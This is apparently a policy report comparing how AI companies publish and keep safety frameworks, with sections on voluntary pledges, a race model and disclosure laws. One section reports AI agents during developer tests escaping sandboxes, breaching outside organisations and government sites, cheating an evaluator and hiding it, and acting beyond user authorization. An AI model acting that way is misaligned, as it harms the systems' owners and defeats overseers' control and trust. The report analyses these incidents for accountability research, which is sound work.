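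Companies that want to shape future rules have a better reason to speak publicly about safety. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53, which is now law. It has since pitched its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company with public safety policies can offer them to lawmakers as a template. But companies gain this influence through proposals about models that lawmakers can already picture, so it gives them little reason to explain how they would align a superintelligence.

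### Why some companies publish more

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same pressure from courts, competitors and investors as Meta and xAI, yet they publish more about their approach to safety. Something other than these pressures must explain the difference.

| Company | Founding purpose | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Main business | Who controls it | Home | Existential safety grade |
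|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safer AI development | 46 | Models, mostly for businesses | Founders, with a trust that elects most directors | US | D+ |
| OpenAI | AI that benefits humanity | 28 | ChatGPT and business services | Nonprofit foundation | US | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | General AI | 40 | Models for Google's products | Alphabet | UK and US | D |
| Meta | Social networking | 9 | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg | US | F |
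| xAI | Understanding the universe | 0 | Chatbot | Musk, through SpaceX | US | F |
| SSI | Safe superintelligence | None published | None | Founders and investors | US and Israel | Not graded |
| Alibaba | Online commerce | 4 | Commerce and cloud services | Partnership of senior managers | China | F |
| Mistral | Open models from Europe | 0 | Models, mostly for businesses | Founders and investors | France | F |

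Founding purpose explains a good deal about how much a company publishes. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. But SSI has the most safety-minded purpose in the table and the shortest public record, and Musk feared AI long before he founded xAI. Leaders who worry about the technology may be open or secretive, depending on what they think rivals would do with the information.

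The number of safety papers correlates most closely with the grades, though this is partly because the Future of Life Institute counts technical safety research and support for outside researchers within the same domain. The figures also don't establish which came first, because a large team makes it easier to publish and a company that wants to publish hires a large team.

Selling to businesses doesn't explain the differences between the companies well, since Mistral and Alibaba also do it and both got an F. Ownership doesn't explain them well either. The Anthropic founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes, so Anthropic is founder-controlled, as Meta is. Founder control makes a company more likely to do what its founders want, and Zuckerberg and the Amodeis want different things. Jurisdiction is no better an explanation, because Anthropic and xAI are both American, and the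 three companies that failed the Index overall come from the United States, China and France.

The three leaders also published their first frameworks early, between September 2023 and May 2024, when the most dangerous capabilities seemed further off and promises to pause were easier to make. All three have since weakened those promises, as has Meta, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some of the companies cited competitors. This fits the incentive account, in which companies readily publish promises that don't yet constrain them and retreat once they do. By then, staff, customers and lawmakers expected these companies to have a framework, so withdrawing it would have hurt them more than never having had one.

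Incentives therefore better explain why none of the companies has published a superintelligence strategy than why the companies differ from one another. Even Anthropic, with its history, its staff and $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, hasn't published one, so a lack of money isn't the reason.

The table can't support many other conclusions, because five yes-or-no features make 32 possible kinds of company and it covers only ten, counting DeepSeek and Z.ai. Several features also occur together, as safety-minded founders and large safety teams do at Anthropic, so their effects are hard to separate. Changes within one company are more informative because many of its features stay fixed. xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, after SpaceX had bought it, and it dropped its numerical limits in the month SpaceX went public. Meta answered for the first time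 in 2026 and added loss of control to its framework, about a year after Zuckerberg rebuilt its AI leadership around Alexandr Wang. Musk ran xAI and Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout, and both companies stayed in the US, so neither the founder nor the home country can explain the changes. The new owner might explain xAI's changes, but several co-founders left in the same months, and European rules were pushing the company to rewrite its framework anyway.

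## Whether published plans change what companies do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about safety than their rivals, but this helps the public only if it changes how they behave. Critics of Meta, xAI and SSI have a serious complaint if a published plan would restrain a company trying to build superintelligence, but otherwise they are objecting only to a missing document.

A plan could restrain a company because staff have to agree in advance on what would make them stop, and because outsiders can embarrass or sue a company that doesn't stop. But a company may write down only what it already intended to do, or rewrite the plan once it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders also can't embarrass a company unless they check whether it is following its plan. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post about the pledges companies made in May 2024, complained that people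 gave almost no attention to whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were following their frameworks. Researchers have since started to check whether companies do.

No company has published a strategy for superintelligence, so no one can check whether one would change what a company does. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. All the evidence therefore concerns narrower promises, mostly about current models.

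### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever the documents showed the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

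OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The average is somewhat inflated because companies whose models don't produce sound or images still got full marks for promising to label such content. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, some of the apparent compliance comes from companies promising to do what they already did.

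The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, when there were 20 signatories, eight still had no framework. Three of the twelve existing frameworks predated the summit, so the pledge prompted at most nine.

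*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what the twelve frameworks commit companies to, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions already in use would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting one another's provisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, so G42's third-place result deserves some caution.

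| Company | White House promises kept, on public evidence | Strength of framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| SSI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework |

The companies at the centre of this dispute are mostly missing from the compliance data. SSI, Alibaba and DeepSeek made neither set of promises, so they can't be scored on keeping them.

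### Companies that rewrite their promises

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through the public versions of all twelve frameworks. For each substantial change, Zhu checked whether readers could learn of it from the company's own account of the revision alone. In 64% of cases, the account didn't specify what had changed and in which direction. In 30%, it didn't mention even the general kind of commitment affected. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

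xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, so a reader can see each altered word. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed text while keeping the same address or version number.

These figures have limitations. Zhu worked alone, designed the coding rules, and used a Claude model for the first round of coding. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Still, the figures broadly agree with the complaint by AI Safety Index reviewers that leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause.

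Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders trying to hold the company to account. A framework that engineers follow can still prevent an accident even if the public can't enforce it, but outsiders then have to find out whether the engineers follow it.

### Doing and reporting

Scores based on public documents measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Suppose two companies each carry out 24 of the 30 practices in the White House study. If one documents all 24 and the other only 12, they score 80% and 40%, although they are equally careful. A third company could score well by describing practices that it carries out badly or has abandoned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, which most of the promises didn't require.

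The promise to report publicly is the exception, because disclosing is what the company promised to do. Companies averaged 64% on this promise. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, got 71%, losing points for not reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

A published plan doesn't always change what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. They also note that Grok 4 scored above the example thresholds for hacking tests in xAI's draft framework, and that the next version dropped those thresholds. xAI hadn't strictly broken a rule, but it didn't hold back Grok 4, its first major release after writing the draft.

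The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". As evidence, it contrasts reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Outsiders have few better ways to judge what companies do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardized audits.

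### AI agents that broke into outside systems

The events of 2026 are a harder test of published plans than any score. AI agents from four companies got into other organizations' systems while their developers were testing them, and all four companies had frameworks on METR's December 2025 list.

| Company | What happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of an isolated test in July and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing company | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents and published a report |
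| Anthropic | Claude models gained access to three outside organizations during tests | Anthropic announced it in July |
| Google | Gemini hacked three companies | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September |
| Meta | A Meta system entered other companies' systems during tests | Press reports by late September |

The Google entry is based on a Reuters headline cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and the Meta entry on one sentence in The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, so neither gives much information about severity.

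The OpenAI case is the best documented. *Who Can Say No?* recounts a United Nations scientific panel's description of how agents bypassed network restrictions between May and July, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI's models also accessed four Australian government websites without authorization. One of the breaches happened in June, but Australia heard about it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox, and OpenAI apologized.

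These incidents mostly suggest that the frameworks had a gap, not that the companies ignored them. The frameworks were mostly written for a different danger. METR describes the hacking risk they address as models helping malicious people carry out cyberattacks. In the summer's incidents no criminal was involved, and the agents did the damage during their developers' own tests. However, OpenAI's framework does require security controls while the company develops models with a high level of hacking ability, so a breakout may count as a failure to follow it.

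That should worry anyone who relies on frameworks as a substitute for a superintelligence strategy. Such a strategy would have to cover how a company keeps control of a system during training and testing, which is when these four companies lost control. Nobody can say whether writing one would have prevented the breaches, but at least some engineers would have had to ask how an agent might get out.

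### Pauses and a withheld model

In August 2026, OpenAI took a step that closely matched its published framework, which requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level even during development. It announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI might have done the same without a framework, but it had published the threshold in advance and acted when the model seemed close to it.

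OpenAI's better-known decision is weaker evidence. On 28 September, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models, so OpenAI withheld a model that was better in one commercially useful respect.

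But OpenAI's framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Acting without a user's permission isn't one of them. So OpenAI apparently stopped the release over a standard that isn't in the framework, and Jain didn't say what result would have met it. If OpenAI releases a similar model next year, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard. They could judge the August pause better because the "Critical" level already had a published definition.

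OpenAI also suspended training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had fixed the problem. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies published accounts of their incidents.

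OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, Florida was suing OpenAI, and OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies. A company under that much pressure might slow down regardless of what it had published.

Companies also hold products back without a relevant published rule. The clearest example is Z.ai, which delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 despite having no published framework. But if it had released them on time, nobody could have accused it of breaking a promise.

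### What is known about SSI, xAI and the Chinese developers

The September press accounts of agents entering outside systems name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not SSI, xAI or any Chinese developer. This is at most weak evidence in favour of the quieter companies.

Suppose a company had four incidents, each with a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the company would probably have a clean public record. If each incident had a 75% chance of becoming public, the chance of a clean public record would be less than 1%. The quieter companies disclose little about anything else, so they are probably closer to the first case.

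They also report less about the models they release. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' model reports into trading cards, had 28 cards covering models released up to September 2026. Nine were for OpenAI models and seven for Anthropic's, while xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had one each and Alibaba and SSI had none. These counts are a rough guide because Free Systems chooses which models to include, and SSI has not released a model.

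Victims can make an incident public, as Hugging Face did, even if the developer says nothing. But a victim may not know whose agent broke in, and an agent that reads a website without permission may leave little trace. A company that never reviews its agents' records could also have incidents it doesn't know about.

The companies that report fewer incidents may also have had fewer. OpenAI runs a very large number of agents, and a lab with about 50 employees or a limited supply of chips may run far fewer. DeepSeek's models are less capable than the leading models, so they should be less able to break out of a test. Without figures for how much testing each company does, incident counts are weak evidence of which company is more careful.

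### A comparison that would settle it

Published plans let outsiders notice when a company breaks or weakens a promise, as they did with Grok 4. They may also affect companies' decisions, and OpenAI's August pause is the best example. There is no evidence yet that a published plan has prevented an accident.

Researchers could look for every case in which a model reached a published threshold and check whether the company did what it had said it would. Little can be learned when a rule is easy to follow, so the useful cases are those in which following it meant losing money or time. Researchers could then compare these companies with companies that had no rule but whose models reached the same level. They would still have to separate the effect of the plan from the character of the people who wrote it, since cautious leaders may both publish plans and behave carefully. Studying a single company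 before and after it adopts a stopping rule would help.

They would also need to see inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues point out that an auditor can verify a company's actual practices even when it has made no firm public commitment, so a company like SSI could take part too. Auditors could count breakouts under a common definition and divide the total by the amount of testing, so that small labs could be compared with large ones.

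This kind of access is starting to appear. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and in November METR published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) discusses more generally how third parties should assess companies' safety and security practices. The White House accord also requires outside assessment, but all six signatories have published frameworks. To find out whether frameworks make a difference, researchers would need the same access to companies that have none, such as Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and SSI.

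## How silent developers affect their competitors

Critics of Meta, xAI, SSI and the Chinese developers can also argue that silence weakens safety at other companies. Safeguards take money and time, so a careful company has less reason to keep them if a rival with no stated limits could overtake it. Its leaders may decide that stopping alone would only put a less careful company ahead, and so loosen their own promises.

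This argument combines two complaints about rivals, that they may release dangerous models without safeguards and that they may never disclose what safeguards they have. The leading companies' written provisions mainly cover careless releases. A rival's silence matters when a company's promise depends on evidence about its competitors.

### What the leaders wrote about their rivals

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies when another developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change,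 and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. Critics attacked the line that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. That line also appears in OpenAI's announcement, immediately followed by the conditions.

The clause is harder to use when a rival is silent, because OpenAI would struggle to confirm that the rival lacks safeguards. But OpenAI also considers rivals when it decides whether a release is safe enough, and the three conditions don't apply to that review. Its safety advisory group weighs the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models, using any public evidence of their safeguards. A rival that publishes no evidence may appear to have no safeguards, which makes the baseline risk look higher and OpenAI's own model look like a smaller addition to it.

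When companies judge their models by how much risk they add to what already exists, several can loosen their safeguards one after another. Suppose each poorly guarded model independently has a 50% chance of giving a terrorist workable help. The first model creates a 50% risk, the second adds 25 percentage points, the third 12.5 and the fourth about 6. Each later company can truthfully say that it added less risk than the one before, but the total risk has reached about 94%.

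Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* states that the response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google removed that sentence from the passage on response plans in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and did not restore it in the 2026 version. Both later versions let Google take rivals into account when it judges a release. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own model probably adds little risk. It also argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organizations adopt them.

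*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, says Anthropic has had an escape clause since its first framework in September 2023. The original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower Anthropic's existing safeguards.

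Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names two situations in which the company will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of top research teams in fields that affect the balance of power:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
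- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it is safe. It will then delay until it matches them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors, but it contains no promise to delay when Anthropic has close rivals and at least one can't show that its model is safe. A silent developer could create that situation without doing anything reckless. If SSI told nobody how far it had got, Anthropic might lack clear evidence that it was alone in the lead. If xAI built a highly capable model and published no safety case, Anthropic might lack evidence that every competitor was careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

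| Company | What can loosen its safeguards or promises | How a rival's silence could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Makes the baseline risk look higher, though the clause is harder to use |
| Anthropic | Losing a significant lead, or one close rival without a strong safety case | Leaves Anthropic without the evidence that would oblige it to delay |
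| Google | Similar public models with few protections | Makes rivals' models look less protected |

### Whether silent developers caused the changes

Anthropic's explanations for its retreat give little support to the idea that silent developers caused it, and they don't mention any rival by name. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the think tank RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable hostile states was "currently not possible".

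An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. That description fits OpenAI and Google better than DeepSeek or SSI.

Anthropic wrote its first escape clause before SSI existed and more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, so neither could have prompted it. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1 and two months after xAI launched Grok 3 without a system card. Silent developers may have influenced that decision, but so may competition with Google and Anthropic.

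Rivalry among the three leaders is enough to explain their weaker promises. Even if every silent developer had disappeared in 2024, each leader would still have faced two strong competitors, and none could have relied on the others to stop, because their promises were conditional too. Silent developers may have added pressure, but none of the companies' documents shows that they did. An announcement by OpenAI that it was using its clause against a particular rival would be much better evidence. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI instead paused some of its work and withheld a model while its rivals kept going.

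Leading companies may also influence their followers. Williams and Freund note that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. Meta replaced "Stop" in its framework about two months later, which fits that worry but doesn't prove a connection. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic was right to be honest about a promise it probably wouldn't have kept, but they say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

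Silence also prevents companies from copying one another's good practices. For example, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs about the same, but it can't do this if the competitor keeps the safeguard secret. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since added filters like its own against bioweapon requests.

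### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard mathematical treatment of this problem. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

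A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Under each of three assumptions about what teams know, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

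**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*. The cost is a further *ε* of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting *se*/*µ* equal to 1/*n* gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

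In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they need to catch up.

When every team's capability is public information, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is ∆/*e*, where ∆ is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it would take only 30% of full precautions and run a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take full precautions.

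The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for four sets of values.

| Setting | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. The danger isn't always greater when teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own, and less enmity between teams always reduces it.

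The model's public case closely resembles Anthropic's policy of delaying only while it has a significant lead. In both, the leader has room to be cautious when the second-placed team is far behind. But the model is much simpler than the real race. It has a single winner and a single moment of decision, and it assumes precautions never help a team compete, whereas Anthropic believes customers will pay for safer models.

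### What the model implies about publishing safety plans

The finding that information raises risk, which defenders of secrecy could cite, concerns information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues do not compare races where teams reveal their safety levels with races where teams hide them, though they mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement.

Their setup can be extended to cover a simple case. Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 and no information about capabilities. Without any announcements, both choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose one team publicly binds itself to complete safety before the other chooses. The other team's payoff is its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning, which comes to

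*s* × (1 − *s*²/2).

The uncommitted team's expected payoff is highest at a safety level of *s* ≈ 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the overall chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The uncommitted team skimps less on safety because a rival that has slowed itself down is easier to beat. The committed team also does better. It wins only a third of the time but always safely, so its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

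This result depends on the promise being binding. If the committed team could secretly lower its safety, it would gain by dropping to about 0.70. Its rival would expect that and lower its own safety too, and both would end up back at 0.5. In this model, a published plan that outsiders can't check has no more effect than silence. A plan with a competitor clause falls somewhere between a binding promise and silence, depending on how easily the company can use the clause.

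The extension covers only two teams, with numbers chosen for convenience, so the 12% isn't a forecast. It does suggest that the warning about information shouldn't be applied to safety plans. A plan could still reveal something about capabilities, for instance if a company announced that it had reached a stopping point. But a company can publish its rules without its progress, the reverse of what SSI has done. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for an agreement.

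### Agreements to slow down

If companies loosen their limits because rivals might not keep theirs, one remedy is to agree on limits together. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay proposing this in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, then coordinate with one another on pace, and governments would then coordinate internationally. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

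Sam Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment. Musk promised nothing on behalf of xAI, which had recently removed its numerical safety limits.

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord.

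| Company | Response to Amodei's essay | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its chief executive wrote it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Endorsed, with a promise on evaluators | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed in principle | Yes, through Google |
| xAI | Endorsed in principle | Yes |
| Meta | Not among the endorsers in The Indian Express | Yes |
| SSI | Not among the endorsers in The Indian Express | No |
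| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not among the endorsers in The Indian Express | No |

Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, was the sixth signatory. Microsoft didn't sign, although the head of its AI division has written publicly about building superintelligence.

The accord is closest to Amodei's first step, since it gives outsiders a role in checking companies but isn't an agreement about how fast to go. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators. Coordinating on pace is harder. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so companies would probably want government approval first. Meta is also unlikely to volunteer, since Zuckerberg warned in August against even short delays.

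Silent developers have more influence over proposals for a full pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and they left open what would trigger or end a pause and who would decide.

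If company leaders agree to pause only when every major developer joins and compliance can be verified, any major Chinese developer that stays out could prevent a pause. A company that joined but let nobody check its work would fail the verification requirement. The leaders chose these terms, so a silent rival gives them a convenient reason to keep going. They could test their own sincerity by offering a shorter pause that doesn't depend on every company joining.

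### Developers that trail the frontier

The case for ignoring silent developers is that most of them are behind. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leaders. If the leaders paused for six months and DeepSeek kept its previous speed, it would still be two months behind when they resumed. After a year's pause, it would be four months ahead. DeepSeek might also slow down during a pause, because it would have fewer new ideas to copy from the leaders. The leaders could therefore pause for some months and stay ahead, even without DeepSeek's agreement.

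The competitor provisions also leave out most developers that trail the leader. Anthropic counts only rivals that have a highly capable model or will soon have one. In the race model with public information, only the second-placed team affects the leader's choice. This is good reason to doubt that a leader could justify skipping precautions on its most advanced system today by pointing to Chinese developers.

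A rival's lag is less reassuring when the danger is misuse, because OpenAI's thresholds are fixed levels of ability that a rival eight months behind can still cross later. If that rival released the weights without effective safeguards, it would permanently raise the baseline risk, and OpenAI could argue that its own safeguards now achieved less. The hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggest that this problem is close.

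CAISI's estimate also covers only one Chinese developer at one point in the year. It doesn't cover xAI or Meta, which claimed in October to have reached the frontier. Nobody outside SSI and its investors can tell how close SSI is to the frontier. NVIDIA's investment is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, but investors have misjudged unreleased products before.

Finding out how far along SSI is could make the race safer or more dangerous. If SSI turned out to be far behind, Anthropic could more easily conclude that it had a significant lead, and its promise to delay would be more likely to apply. If SSI turned out to be close, the promise would lapse, and in the race model the leader takes the greatest risks when its lead is narrow.

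## What disclosure laws require and which companies they miss

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, whereas China's binding rules deal mostly with content. The four laws apply to Meta and xAI but require almost nothing of SSI. Outsiders can't tell how much of these laws applies to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

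### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the act, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained or started training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

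A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which stay confidential.

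The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, how it protects unreleased models against theft, and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

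Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its release date and intended uses, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

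The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

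### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, while the EU took a different approach.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (filing), January 2028 (frameworks) | August 2025 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
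| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The public | Mainly the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

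The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, which gives regulators stronger grounds to reject a vague framework. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, and a new state office will publish a list of those that have filed. The list should show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers.

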